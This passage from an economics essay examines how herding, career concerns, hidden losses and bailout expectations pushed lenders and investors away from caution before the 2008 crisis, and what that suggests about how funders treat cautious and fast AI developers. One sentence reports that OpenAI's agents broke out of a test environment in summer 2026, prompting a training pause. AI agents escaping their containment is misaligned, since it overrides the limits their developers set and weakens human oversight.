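A funding round is close to the fixed-price case, because the lead investor negotiates a price and those who join later usually pay the same. Prices adjust between rounds, but perhaps only a few times a year. The price objection is therefore stronger for Anthropic, now that its shares trade publicly, than for OpenAI, which has postponed its listing. If herds of refusal last longer than herds of investment, a private developer that falls out of favor for holding back could stay out of favor for a long time, because funders who have stopped investing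 generate no new information about whether they were right to stop.

### Managers who protect their reputations

Professional managers invest other people's money, and concern for their own careers can lead them to copy others and ignore substantial private information. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) showed this with a model in which two managers, who care only about how able they appear, consider the same investment. Able managers receive informative private evidence and the rest receive noise, but neither the managers nor their employers know who is able. One manager decides first, and the second sees that decision before making his own. Employers then observe both choices and how the investment turned out.

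Scharfstein and Stein assumed that able managers' evidence is correlated, so that they tend to be right or wrong together. Suppose half of all managers are able. Able managers' evidence is right 80% of the time, two able managers always see the same evidence, and everyone else is right half the time. The investment is equally likely to succeed or fail. If employers believe that both managers followed their own evidence, Bayes' rule gives these probabilities that the second manager is able:

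| | First manager right | First manager wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Second manager right | 65% | 53% |
| Second manager wrong | 13% | 46% |

A second manager who fails alone looks incompetent. If the first manager fails too, the second's reputation barely suffers, because two able managers could have had the same bad luck. When the second manager's evidence contradicts the first manager's choice, success and failure are equally likely. If he follows his own evidence, employers will on average put the chance that he is able at 33%. If he copies the first manager, the average is 56%, so he copies. Employers who realize he would copy regardless of his evidence learn nothing from his agreement and leave their estimate at 50%, which is still better for him than 33%.

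A manager protecting his reputation may copy an investment that he expects to lose money, whereas an investor in a cascade copies others because she thinks they are probably right.

Ottaviani and Sørensen's 2000 comment, also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, corrected one point in the original argument. Scharfstein and Stein had claimed that herding requires correlated evidence. Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that this is true only in a special case of the model, which in the example above is exactly even odds of success. With independent evidence and even odds, the second manager expects a rating of 45% whether he copies the first or not. But if the odds of success start at 60% and the first manager invests, contrary evidence only brings the second manager's estimate of the odds back to 60%. Investing is still more likely to prove right, and his expected rating is 48% if he invests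 and 42% if he declines, so he invests whatever his own evidence indicates. In a long enough line of managers, someone will start to herd whatever the initial odds.

They also found that managers who know a good deal about their own ability have a reason to stand out instead of herding, and that some weak managers contradict the crowd just to look confident. Managers who know only a moderate amount about their own ability may herd only if their evidence is correlated.

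This mechanism applies to AI funders whose careers depend on outsiders' opinions of a few visible choices. It fits venture capital partners and mutual fund managers well, and may also fit executives who invest for a cloud company. Common information strengthens it, because funders who all relied on the same benchmarks and outside evaluators can more easily blame a failure on bad luck. Whether the pressure favors fast or careful developers depends on what most funders are doing. A manager who backs a slow developer while her peers back fast ones risks failing alone. Backing a careful developer may have become easier to defend after the heads of four leading developers endorsed a slower pace in September 2026.

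Comparing managers who have the same information but different amounts at stake in their careers could distinguish reputational herding from independent agreement. A manager who copies others to protect her reputation should copy less when she invests her own money in private. If she reached the popular view by herself, or joined a cascade, she should invest her own money the same way she invests her clients' money.

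### Losses that nobody wants to admit first

Managers can also follow one another in concealing losses. Rajan (1994), in *Why Bank Credit Policies Fluctuate*, argued that bank managers with short horizons set lending policies based partly on what other banks are doing. Outsiders see only a bank's reported earnings, so a manager who knows a borrower is in trouble can hide the loss for a while by lending the borrower enough to keep up its payments. This usually leads to a bigger loss later. Outsiders judge a bank more harshly for reporting losses when its rivals report profits than when many banks report losses, because widespread losses may be due to the whole economy.

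An example with invented numbers shows how this produces sudden changes. Suppose that admitting a loss damages a manager's reputation by 3 units if no rival has admitted one, and that the damage falls evenly to 1 unit when all rivals have. Hiding the loss adds 4 units to what the bank eventually loses. A manager who expects to have changed jobs by then counts only half of that, or 2 units, and so hides the loss until half of the rivals have admitted theirs. After that, all the managers admit losses and tighten lending together. A manager who counted the full 4 units would have admitted the loss at the start. Rajan found support for his theory in the New England banking crisis of the early 1990s.

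Funders of private AI developers could be in a similar position. A fund values its stake largely by the price of the last round. If it knows that a developer has a serious problem, it can help finance another round at the old price to avoid reporting a loss. This would protect the developer from its funders for a time, whether the problem was a costly safety delay or a hidden safety failure. Selection would be weak for several years and severe afterward. The mechanism operates only when employers or clients judge managers before the investment matures and the asset has no market price. It should therefore affect stakes in OpenAI more than listed shares in Anthropic.

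The timing of write-downs, when funds lower the stated value of a stake, can show whether funds are judging independently or hiding losses. Funds that judge independently are likely to write down a stake soon after bad news about the developer, while funds that are hiding losses are likely to wait until other funds write down theirs, even if the news is months old.

### Clients who withdraw their money

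A fund manager who is willing to bet against the market may still be unable to. In *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997), Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny modeled specialist fund managers who know that an asset is underpriced and invest clients' money in it. The clients don't know this and judge the manager by recent returns. If the price falls further before it recovers, they can't tell whether the manager was wrong or just early, and some of them withdraw their money.

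Suppose a fund puts $100 million into shares of a developer that has delayed a model, because its manager knows investors have overestimated the cost of the delay. The shares then fall another 20%, leaving the holding worth $80 million. If clients withdraw two dollars for each dollar lost, the manager must sell half the shares at their lowest price to pay out $40 million. When the shares recover fully, the remaining $40 million grows to $50 million. The manager was right about the company's value, yet the fund and its clients have lost $10 million between them. Managers who foresee such withdrawals invest less, so mistaken prices last longer. The manager in this model never disregards private information, but the price doesn't reflect it because the clients who own the money don't have it.

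The same thing can happen to a fund that avoids incautious developers. In the earlier example of patient capital, cautious developers came out ahead only in the sixth year, and a fund whose clients left in the third would not be there to benefit.

How far this mechanism applies to AI depends on who supplies the money. Clients can leave a mutual fund any day, and many hedge funds within months. Venture funds usually hold their clients' money for about ten years, but venture firms raise new funds every few years, often before the previous ones have shown results. Amazon and Google invest their own money, so no clients can withdraw it. The mechanism is therefore weak for some of the largest AI funders and probably stronger for investors in listed shares. It could be tested by comparing how funds trade after a developer announces a delay and its shares fall. If the mechanism is at work, funds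 facing withdrawals should sell while funds with locked-in money hold on or buy. If investors had independently concluded that the delay was a mistake, both groups would sell.

Short horizons also affect what information investors study. *Herd on the Street*, by Froot, Scharfstein and Stein, showed that speculators who must sell soon may all study the same information, because they profit only if other traders act on it before they sell. They may even study information unrelated to an asset's long-run value. A funder who plans to sell within a year may thus study a benchmark score that other investors follow and ignore a safety evaluation that others don't read. Public evidence that a developer's caution was justified could then have no effect on its share price.

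### Reasons to fail together

Banks may also take the same risks as their rivals because they expect a rescue if they all fail at once, a problem known as collective moral hazard. In *Too Many to Fail* (2007), Viral Acharya and Tanju Yorulmazer modeled how a regulator deals with failed banks. When only a few fail, healthy banks can buy them. When many fail, too few healthy buyers remain and the regulator finds it cheaper to rescue some of them, which banks anticipate when they choose their investments.

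Suppose each of two banks has a 10% chance of failing, and the regulator rescues them only if both fail. If they make unrelated loans, both fail 1% of the time, so a bank that fails has a one-in-ten chance of rescue. If they make the same loans, whenever one fails the other does too, and both are rescued. But a bank that survives alone can buy its failed rival cheaply, which gives it a reason to make different loans. Acharya and Yorulmazer found that small banks have a stronger incentive to herd than large ones.

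Emmanuel Farhi and Jean Tirole, in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (2012), found a similar incentive in banks' borrowing. When many banks depend on short-term debt, a central bank facing a crisis has good reason to cut interest rates, which helps every bank that needs to borrow again. Each bank therefore has more reason to borrow short-term when others do. A prudent bank gives up profit in good years and benefits little from the rescue.

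In the growth models described earlier, a disaster that struck all developers equally did not affect which of them gained share. An expected rescue, by contrast, makes failing together less damaging than failing alone, so a developer that held back would miss the profits of a boom and much of the protection when it ended. This would influence AI funders only if they expected someone to rescue developers, and to be more willing to do so when several were failing. Suppliers such as Amazon and Google could rescue a single developer to save their own investments and contracts, but a failure of the whole industry would weaken them as well. In that case, a government is the more likely rescuer, especially one that sees AI as a matter of national security.

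Funders in this situation may understand the risks perfectly, so better information would not change their behavior, but different terms of rescue would. If a government credibly announced that shareholders and lenders would bear the losses in any rescue, funders who had been counting on public money would probably spread their investments more widely or demand more caution. Funders who had independently decided that the risk was small would have little reason to react.

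## Lending standards before the 2008 financial crisis

The American mortgage boom of the early 2000s is a good place to look for market selection against caution because it is unusually well documented. Lenders had to report most home loan applications to the government, investors traded many lenders' shares every day, and official inquiries later obtained internal emails and interviewed executives.

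Lending standards are the conditions a borrower must meet to get a loan, such as proof of income or a large down payment. A lender that keeps its standards while rivals relax theirs loses business, much as a frontier developer does when it holds back. In the boom before the crisis, lending grew fastest in subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with weak credit records. *Credit Booms and Lending Standards* (Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven, 2009) reports that new subprime lending almost tripled between 2000 and 2006, to $600 billion a year, and rose from 9% to 20% of all new mortgages. Lenders sold many of their loans to banks, which bundled them and sold investors the right to the borrowers' payments. This practice, called securitization, let a lender collect its money before anyone knew whether the borrower would repay.

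### Competition and loan denials

Dell'Ariccia and colleagues studied more than 50 million loan applications from 387 metropolitan areas between 2000 and 2006. The records don't show which loans were subprime, so the researchers used a government list of lenders that specialized in subprime loans. They measured lending standards mainly by the denial rate, the share of applications that lenders turn down. On average, subprime lenders denied half of their applications, while prime lenders, who serve people with good credit, denied 18%.

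They compared each area with itself over time, after removing changes that affected the whole country in a given year and controlling for local incomes, unemployment, population and house prices. The estimates imply that the denial rate among subprime lenders fell by about 2 percentage points when applications doubled, by almost 5 when the number of competing lenders doubled, and by about 3 when annual house price growth was 10 points higher. Prime lenders, by contrast, denied a larger share of applications as the number of applications grew, and having more competitors made no measurable difference to them.

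Denials could also fall because better borrowers apply. To check this, Dell'Ariccia and colleagues used lenders' treatment of different kinds of applicants in 2000 to predict later denials, then studied the gap between predicted and actual denials. The subprime result was only slightly weaker. The records contain no credit scores, so this check would miss an improvement in applicants' credit histories. Such an improvement is unlikely to be the main explanation, though, because missed payments later rose most sharply in the areas where lending had grown fastest.

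The arrival of new lenders gives the most direct evidence on competitive pressure. For every 10 percentage points of an area's subprime applications that went to newcomers, existing subprime lenders lowered their denial rate, which averaged 51%, by about 1.5 points. Prime lenders lowered theirs by only 0.2 points. The newcomers could borrow at 2.7%, compared with 2.9% for existing lenders, and Dell'Ariccia and colleagues concluded that local lenders had cut their standards to compete. This is adaptation, since the same firms changed their behavior. The growth of subprime lending from 9% to 20% of the market looks more like selection, because business moved toward firms that specialized in riskier borrowers.

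The effect of entry was modest. Even if newcomers took a quarter of the applications, local lenders' denial rate would fall from 51% to about 47%. A lender can also relax its standards without changing its denial rate, by approving the same people for larger loans. Subprime lenders did this as well, and their loans grew relative to borrowers' incomes in areas with more applications and more competitors.

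It is less certain that the newcomers caused the change. Lenders may enter a city because everyone expects its house prices to rise, and local lenders may relax their standards for the same reason. Dell'Ariccia and colleagues found almost no correlation between local lenders' earlier denial rates and later entry, so strict local lenders probably didn't attract the newcomers, but shared optimism could still explain both the entry and the looser standards. When they isolated the loan demand that came from people moving into an area, the effect of applications became much larger and the link between leniency and the number of competitors disappeared. The published version, *Credit booms and lending standards* (Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven, 2012), focuses on growing demand for loans, and its summary no longer mentions entry. It adds that lenders in fast-growing areas paid less attention to the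 size of a loan relative to the applicant's income. The evidence that booms lower standards is therefore stronger than the evidence that competitors do.

Securitization had a clearer effect. In the 2009 estimates, subprime denial rates were about 1.2 percentage points lower up to 2003, and 2.3 points lower from 2004, where lenders sold an extra 10% of their loans within a year. Lenders have less reason to examine borrowers if someone else will bear the loss.

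Earlier lending booms followed a similar course. New England banks lent heavily against property in the 1980s, and when property prices fell, they reported large losses and cut lending at about the same time. Rajan took this as support for his model, in which managers hide losses until their rivals admit theirs. But the fall in prices would have hurt all the banks at once anyway, so the timing alone can't show that they were watching one another.

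Allen Berger and Gregory Udell (2004), in *The Institutional Memory Hypothesis and the Procyclicality of Bank Lending Behavior*, proposed that loan officers become worse at recognizing bad borrowers if they have never seen a wave of defaults or saw one long ago. This would lower lending standards even at a bank with no competitors. They tested the hypothesis on US banks from 1980 to 2000, using interest rates on more than two million loans, data on loan growth, and surveys of bank managers. Banks lent more, and on easier terms, the longer it had been since their own last peak in loan losses. Because different banks had their peaks in different years, the national business cycle can't fully explain the pattern.

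### What holding out cost lenders

The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission collected the best evidence on decisions inside mortgage companies. Its members disagreed about what caused the crisis, and their January 2011 report included 126 pages of dissenting views (FDLP, *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report*, a notice to US government libraries). In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Keith Hennessey*, Hennessey (2011) rejected the view that too little regulation explained the crisis as a whole, and put part of the blame on government housing policy. But he agreed that risky lending by companies other than banks had done tremendous damage.

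Fannie Mae, a government-chartered company that bought mortgages from lenders and guaranteed them, faced the choice most openly. According to *All In*, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's chapter on the last years of the boom, Fannie's biggest supplier, Countrywide, relaxed its standards, and Fannie refused to buy the new loans. Countrywide then sold a shrinking share of its mortgages to Fannie. In mid-2005 Thomas Lund, who ran Fannie's single-family home business, told colleagues that they could stay the course or "meet the market where the market is". Staying the course would protect the company's capital and the quality of its loans, but he expected it to lower earnings, reduce market share and weaken relationships with customers.

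Executives from Citibank, Fannie Mae's second-largest supplier of mortgages, told Fannie's board that the company could not keep its existing lending standards. Citibank stood to gain if Fannie bought riskier loans. The board decided to keep the standards for the time being while preparing to compete in riskier mortgages. Within months Fannie was buying more of these mortgages, and the board later approved a push into subprime. Profits held up at first, but the government took control of the company in September 2008.

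Some critics blame Fannie's purchases on government targets for lending to people with lower incomes. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission interviewed dozens of current and former employees and regulators, and all but two said the targets were not the main reason. Executives cited the targets as one reason, along with lost market share, requests from lenders, and shareholders who wanted growth and profits. Their testimony deserves some weight because blaming the targets would have been a convenient excuse.

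Wells Fargo didn't offer option ARMs, adjustable-rate mortgages that let borrowers pay less than the interest they owed and add the rest to their debt. In its 2007 annual report, the bank told shareholders that avoiding these loans had reduced its market share by two to four percentage points. The estimate comes from a company praising its own prudence, and the bank was not careful in everything. A former fraud analyst there told the commission that Wells Fargo went ahead with at least half of the loans she had flagged. Still, the disadvantage turned out to be temporary. In 2008 Wells Fargo bought Wachovia, a bank with more assets than its own, which had acquired a large option-ARM lender near the peak of the boom.

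Other firms expanded because they were behind. UBS, a Swiss bank, explained its losses in an April 2008 report to shareholders, which the finance blog The Recapitulator (2008) quotes at length. The bank's bond business had been falling in the industry rankings since 2002. An outside consultant compared the business with the top three firms in each product and advised UBS to close the widest gaps, including one in subprime mortgages. The consultant did not consider how much risk UBS could bear.

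The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008) confirms UBS's own account and describes how the pressure to catch up contributed to the bank's mistakes. Some competitors began reducing their exposure to American housing in the third quarter of 2006, but UBS's traders were still adding to theirs in the second quarter of 2007. *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, a Risk.net article, notes that the traders were asking for higher risk limits while the bank's own analysts warned about subprime. By mid-2008 UBS had written off about $42.8 billion.

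About half of that loss came from "super senior" securities, whose holders would lose money only after every other layer of investors had lost theirs. They paid so little interest that outsiders didn't want them, so UBS kept about $50 billion of them. Its traders could afford to hold them because the bank lent to every department on the same cheap terms, whatever they did with the money. The bank's directors were not reckless by the standards of the time and repeatedly refused requests for higher limits. After losing money on Swiss commercial mortgages in the 1990s, UBS had come to prefer securities that it could sell quickly, and this preference led it toward the assets that caused its next crisis.

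Some executives expanded their lending even though they saw the danger. National Mortgage Professional's *FCIC Report* quotes a letter of September 1, 2004, in which Angelo Mozilo, the head of Countrywide, warned his executives that stretching credit standards could bring "catastrophic consequences". He included Countrywide among the lenders whose loans were getting worse. Three months later he announced plans to double the company's market share to 30%, according to UQ Business School's *How Countrywide brought the house down*. Firms in the race models behave the same way when none of them can slow the others down.

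Charles Prince, the chief executive of Citigroup, gave the best-known description of the pressure in July 2007. He said things would get complicated when the music stopped, but until then "you've got to get up and dance". He was talking about leveraged loans, which banks make to companies that already have a lot of debt, though people often quote the remark as a comment on subprime mortgages. Private equity firms were using these loans to buy companies, and credit was so plentiful that the firms could demand very easy terms. Citigroup was still expanding this business when Prince spoke.

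Prince later told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that no bank could credibly have withdrawn alone, and that he had suggested regulators tighten standards for all banks. He was defending his reputation by then, but his position resembles that of the AI executives who in September 2026 called for a slower pace across the industry while their own companies kept building.

Lenders also sidelined the employees responsible for raising concerns about risk. At New Century, the second-largest subprime lender, quality-control staff reported severe errors in the loans they checked. The chief operating officer recommended leaving their results out of the statistics on loan performance, and the company later closed the department and dismissed its staff. Freddie Mac, Fannie Mae's main competitor, fired its chief risk officer, David Andrukonis. Its chief executive, Richard Syron, said one reason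 was a disagreement over the danger of relaxing standards, and admitted that Andrukonis had predicted the market better than most people. Lehman Brothers made its largest investment in commercial property without consulting its risk officer.

When Fannie Mae's chairman introduced Enrico Dallavecchia as the new chief risk officer, he assured managers that Dallavecchia had not come to dampen business. Dallavecchia later complained in an email to the chief executive that the company planned to cut his budget while taking on more risk. He told the commission that he had been tired and upset when he wrote the email, and that it overstated his opinion. Another Fannie manager, Mark Winer, had a model showing that the company charged too little to guarantee risky loans. A senior executive asked him, "Can you show me why you think you're right and everyone else is wrong?" The company had little past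 data on such loans, so doubts about the model were reasonable. But the executive was sustaining an information cascade by treating rivals' prices as better evidence than his own company's analysis.

Most of these firms failed or needed rescue, and investigators looked hardest at them. Risk officers who raised false alarms, or whom managers overruled without harm, left less of a record. Careful people sometimes lost their jobs or influence in these cases, but it's impossible to tell from them how often this happened across the industry.

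### How shareholders valued fast growth

*Why Does Fast Loan Growth Predict Poor Performance for Banks?* (Rüdiger Fahlenbrach, Robert Prilmeier and René Stulz, 2018) found that shareholders generally did not mark down the shares of fast-growing banks during the boom, as they would have if they had seen that those banks were making bad loans. The paper ranked US banks by their loan growth over three years, using data from 1973 to 2014. Over the next three years, the shares of the fastest-growing quarter of banks did significantly worse than those of the slowest-growing quarter. The fast growers also became less profitable and had to set aside more money for bad loans.

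The pattern implies that investors had paid too much for shares in fast-growing banks, or too little for shares in slow-growing ones, until the losses appeared. Undervalued shares make it more expensive to raise money, so slow-growing banks were in effect penalized for caution. Some of them may have grown slowly for lack of customers, though, and loan growth is only a rough measure of how careful a bank is.

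In *Credit Expansion and Neglected Crash Risk*, Matthew Baron and Wei Xiong (2017) found the same mistake at the level of whole countries, using data from 20 developed economies between 1920 and 2012. They estimated that after a credit boom larger than 95% of those on record, bank shares returned 37.3 percentage points less than a safe investment over the following three years. Crashes were more likely after such booms, so investors who recognized the risk would have demanded a higher average return as compensation, but shareholders accepted a lower one.

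The banks that did worst in the 2008 crisis had recently been shareholders' favorites. *The Credit Crisis Around the Globe* (Andrea Beltratti and René Stulz, 2012) compared large banks in many countries between July 2007 and December 2008. The worst-performing quarter lost about 87% of their share value on average, while the best-performing quarter lost about 17%. In 2006, the first group had gained about a third and the second about 8%. Banks with more shareholder-friendly boards, measured by standard factors such as directors' independence, also did worse in the crisis. Stronger shareholder control therefore didn't make banks more careful, and it may have made boards more responsive to investors who wanted growth.

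Giving chief executives a large personal stake didn't help either. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, studied nearly 100 US banks. Banks whose chief executives had incentives more closely aligned with shareholders' interests did no better in the crisis, and on some measures did worse. The executives did not sell their shares beforehand, as they presumably would have if they had expected a crash. They lost about $30 million each on average, with a median loss of about $5 million.

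More cautious banks did fare better once the crisis came. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored just over 70 US banking groups on the strength and independence of their risk management, using measures such as whether the chief risk officer was among the highest-paid executives. Groups with higher scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans, a lower risk of extreme losses and better share returns during it. From 1995 to 2010, a period that includes good years as well as bad, groups with higher scores also earned more on their assets. Careful owners may have both appointed strong risk officers and avoided bad loans in other ways, so the officers may account for only part of the difference.

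Capital markets thus favored fast lenders for several years and careful ones afterward, as in the earlier example of patient capital. A fund that bought shares in fast-growing banks in 2003 and sold them at the end of 2006 would probably have done well for its clients.

### Competitive pressure or mistaken beliefs

Lenders may have relaxed their standards because they feared losing business, or because they believed that house prices would keep rising. Falling denial rates and rising share prices fit both explanations, so economists have looked for evidence of what people in the industry believed.

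In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong compared the personal home purchases and sales of 400 mid-level managers in securitization with those of lawyers and of stock analysts who didn't cover housing. Managers who knew about the bubble should have sold their houses in 2004 to 2006, or at least avoided buying bigger ones. On average, the managers in the study did neither, and some groups increased their exposure to housing especially aggressively.

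This test is similar to the earlier one for reputational herding, and its result suggests that the managers sincerely believed in the boom. The test is limited because people also choose homes to suit their families and commutes, and because mid-level managers did not set their companies' strategy.

*Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (Foote, Gerardi and Willen, 2012) argues that investors understood what falling house prices would do but thought a fall unlikely. In 2005, for example, analysts at Lehman Brothers estimated that a pool of subprime loans would lose about 17% of its value if house prices fell by 5% a year for three years, but they gave this scenario a 5% chance. The paper also points out that the firms closest to the mortgage business suffered some of the biggest losses. If those firms had known how bad the loans were, they would have sold all of them.

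Mistaken beliefs best explain why UBS kept $50 billion of mortgage securities and why chief executives kept their shares. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that UBS's managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks to earn bigger bonuses. The managers thought the top credit ratings and the hedges protected the bank. Optimism also explains why lenders were most lenient where house prices were rising fastest.

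Competitive pressure explains the conduct of people who had doubts better than a general change of opinion about house prices does. Lund listed the growing dangers of the mortgage market at the same meeting where he described what Fannie would lose by avoiding them. Mozilo warned of catastrophe and then set out to double his company's market share. If incumbents did lower their standards because newcomers arrived, competition is the better explanation for that too.

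The two explanations can also work together. A lender that sincerely expects house prices to rise will approve more loans, grow faster and hire more people than one that doubts it. Inside a company, the optimists' departments expand while the doubters lose budgets and jobs. After a few years, optimists may control most of the industry's money, even if nobody has changed their mind or lied. In models of noise traders, investors who underestimate risk can come to own most of the wealth in the same way.

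The explanations call for different remedies. A rule that binds every lender lets those that are careless only because their rivals are become more careful. It helps much less if the people writing the rule share the industry's mistake. In the mid-2000s, economists at the US Federal Reserve wrote in an internal memo that even a large fall in house prices would not cause widespread defaults. If they had set a common standard then, it might have been too low.

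### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI developers face pressure much like Fannie Mae's. The lenders that supplied it could sell their loans to Wall Street as soon as Fannie turned them down, and many of Anthropic's customers can leave with little or no notice. Outsiders can also see a lender's or an AI developer's growth every quarter, while its precautions are much harder to judge. AI investors can therefore overvalue growth, just as bank shareholders could.

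A mortgage lender's mistakes came to light fairly quickly, however. By the end of the boom, an increasing share of New Century's loans were defaulting within three months. Within about three years of the market's peak, the losses showed which banks had been careful. The survivors could then buy failed rivals and win back the customers they had lost. Wells Fargo benefited from its caution because the bad loans defaulted while the bank was still in business.

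Some AI failures also appear quickly and can be counted. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in the summer of 2026, the company paused training that same summer. Customers can measure errors, outages and security breaches and punish a developer for them. But a developer could neglect the most serious risks for years without an accident, and the first accident could harm careful developers as badly as careless ones. The kind of correction that rewarded careful banks might then never come. A cautious developer may also find it harder to return to the market than a cautious bank did. Mortgages in 2009 were much the same product as in 2004, but a developer that falls several years behind may lack the models, staff and revenue it needs to catch up.

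Researchers also have far less data on AI. Dell'Ariccia and colleagues could compare hundreds of cities over seven years, using the denial rate as a common measure of lending standards. There are only a handful of frontier developers, they compete in one world market, and safety testing has no equivalent measure.

Many of the people who financed mortgages also expected the government to protect them. Investors lent cheaply to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac because they assumed the state would support the two companies, as it did in 2008. In October of that year, careful and careless banks alike received public money, with Wells Fargo and Citigroup getting $25 billion each. The protection was uneven, since Lehman Brothers' creditors got no rescue and Fannie's shareholders lost nearly everything. It mainly made lenders less cautious, though they usually have the strongest reason for caution because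 they gain little from a borrower's growth and can lose their money if it fails. AI developers have no deposit insurance and no central bank committed to lending to them in a crisis. If the suppliers and lenders now financing data centers expect to bear their own losses, they have a stronger reason than Fannie's creditors did to ask how a developer might fail. But this gives them a reason to protect only the money they have lent, and a serious AI accident could cause far greater losses for other people.

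## What happened to fund managers and analysts who stood apart

Fannie Mae lost business by holding back because lenders could sell their loans elsewhere. People who hold back when investing other people's money risk losing their jobs if their employers run out of patience, or their funds if their clients withdraw. Many of AI's funders are in this position. Stock-market investors and analysts are better documented, and their records help show whether a funder can avoid a popular investment without losing a job or a fund.

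### Fund managers who departed from their peers

Mutual funds, which pool the public's savings to buy shares, provide detailed evidence on dismissals. In *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, Chevalier and Ellison (1999) followed 453 managers who each ran a US stock fund alone at the start of 1992, 1993 or 1994. They counted managers as dismissed if they lost the fund and then either disappeared from the industry's records or managed less money than before. By this definition, an average of 15.5% were dismissed each year. Some probably left by choice, but those who disappeared from the records had performed worse on average than other departing managers.

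Chevalier and Ellison measured a manager's boldness in three ways. They compared the fund's holdings in ten industries with the average for similar funds. They also checked whether the fund took an unusual amount of risk unrelated to the market, and whether it moved with the market unusually strongly or weakly. A fund would be about one standard deviation bolder than average on the industry measure if it held 22 percentage points less in technology than its peers, 22 points more in health care, and the same share in everything else.

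The table gives their estimates of how one standard deviation of extra boldness changed a manager's yearly chance of dismissal, in percentage points, compared with managers who had the same returns.

| Manager's age and result | Unusual industries | Unusual fund-specific risk | Unusual exposure to the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35, trailed the market | +4.5 | +5.5 | +3.2 |
| 35, beat the market | +2.0 | +1.0 | −1.6 |
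| 45, trailed the market | +2.7 | +2.0 | −0.3 |
| 45, beat the market | +0.4 | −2.2 | −1.9 |

Only three of these effects are statistically distinguishable from zero: the two for unusual industries among managers who trailed the market, and the 5.5 points for fund-specific risk. So a young manager who stood apart and did badly was more likely to lose the job than one who did equally badly while investing like other managers. Young managers who stood apart and did well got no clear reward for it.

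Young managers, unlike older ones, also had more to lose than to gain from a gamble. Among those under 45, each percentage point by which a fund trailed the market, after adjusting for risk, raised the chance of dismissal by about 1.7 points, while each point by which it beat the market lowered it by only 0.3. A bet with equal chances of finishing ten points ahead or ten points behind would therefore raise such a manager's chance of dismissal by about 7 points on average.

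Managers seem to have responded to these incentives. A manager ten years younger than average stayed 11% or 12% closer to the typical fund on each measure of boldness.

Employers may have had good reasons for punishing boldness. A company that sells a growth fund has promised its clients a certain kind of investment, and they may object if the manager buys something else. Chevalier and Ellison describe Jeff Vinik, who ran Fidelity's flagship Magellan fund. He moved heavily into cash and bonds in 1996, trailed the market by six percentage points and left that year, despite an outstanding overall record. Clients may also have encouraged dismissals, since replacing an underperforming manager appeared to cut later withdrawals by about half.

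These results don't show that employers punish caution in particular, because managers who hold far more technology shares than their peers count as just as bold as those who hold far fewer. If most funds own AI shares, a young manager takes a career risk either by avoiding them or by putting half the fund into them.

### Analysts who departed from the consensus

Security analysts forecast companies' earnings and advise investors on which shares to buy. *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 2000) found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs for forecasts that departed from the consensus, even when the forecasts were equally accurate. Inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus, published later and revised their forecasts more often.

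The penalty may have shrunk since then. In a master's dissertation, *How Does Past Forecast Behavior Affect Analysts' Employment Outcome?*, Marcelino (2015) applied a similar method to roughly 18,500 US analysts between 1983 and 2013. Marcelino measured boldness by how far an analyst's forecast for a company was from the average of the other analysts' forecasts, then ranked the analysts who covered that company. Bold analysts were still more likely to leave, but the effect was smaller than in the earlier study and weakened after 2003, the year US regulators reached a settlement with the largest investment firms over conflicts of interest in their research. The timing suggests that the new rules helped, although other changes in the industry could have had the same effect.

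Unlike the work on mutual funds, *Analyzing the Analysts* (Hong and Kubik, 2003) distinguished optimists from pessimists. It tracked about 12,000 analysts at 600 brokerage houses from 1983 to 2000 and compared those with similar accuracy. Analysts who often forecast higher earnings than the consensus were 90% more likely than others to move up to a prestigious house and 38% less likely to move down from one. Moves up are rare, at about 1.6% of analysts a year in Marcelino's sample, so even a 90% increase affects few people. Accuracy helped too, but it mattered less during the technology boom of 1996 to 2000 and when an analyst's employer was helping to sell shares in the company the analyst covered.

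Hong and Kubik illustrate this with a staff change at the investment bank Merrill Lynch. Jonathan Cohen, who relied on valuation models and could not endorse technology companies' own projections, left the bank. Merrill then hired Henry Blodget, who was happy to follow those projections. After the shares Blodget had championed collapsed, the bank gave him the highly coveted assignment of covering Microsoft.

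Brokerage houses had a reason to prefer optimistic analysts, because enthusiastic research helped them win trading commissions and contracts to sell new shares. Cloud companies that sell computing power to the developers they fund have a similar conflict of interest, because following an employee's advice to be cautious may reduce their sales.

The pressure to conform can also suppress useful information. Clement and Tse (2005) found that bold forecasts were more accurate than those that followed the herd. This may be partly because analysts with more experience and better records were more willing to be bold.

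### The technology boom of 1998–2000

Technology shares offer a test of what happens to investors who stay out of a boom. Between early 1998 and March 2000, the Nasdaq shares with the highest prices relative to sales roughly quadrupled in value, then lost more than half of those gains by the end of 2000. Economists had long expected well-informed investors to sell or bet against such overpriced shares. Stefan Nagel called this "the main argument for why bubbles could not happen" in an interview for Stanford Graduate School of Business' *When it's Rational to Buy Irrationally Priced Stocks*.

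Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, found that hedge funds had done the opposite. Hedge funds are private funds, mostly for wealthy clients and institutions, that can borrow money and bet on falling prices. The study covered 53 hedge fund managers, using the quarterly reports that large investors must file on their US shareholdings. In March 2000, when the Nasdaq peaked, the managers had 31% of their share portfolios in the expensive technology group, which made up 21% of the whole market. The reports leave out bets on falling prices, so Brunnermeier and Nagel also examined hedge funds' returns and found no sign that such bets had offset the technology holdings.

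Hedge funds had also begun to sell many technology shares before prices fell. On average, they owned 0.54% of a technology company one quarter before its share price peaked and 0.40% at the end of the peak quarter, and they kept selling afterward. They moved money out of shares that were about to fall and into others that were still rising. An investor who copied their technology holdings every quarter would have beaten comparable shares by about 4.5% a quarter, while copying their other holdings would have brought almost no advantage. Brunnermeier and Nagel concluded that the managers had known the shares were overpriced and bought them anyway. The data cover only twelve quarters, so luck remains a possible explanation.

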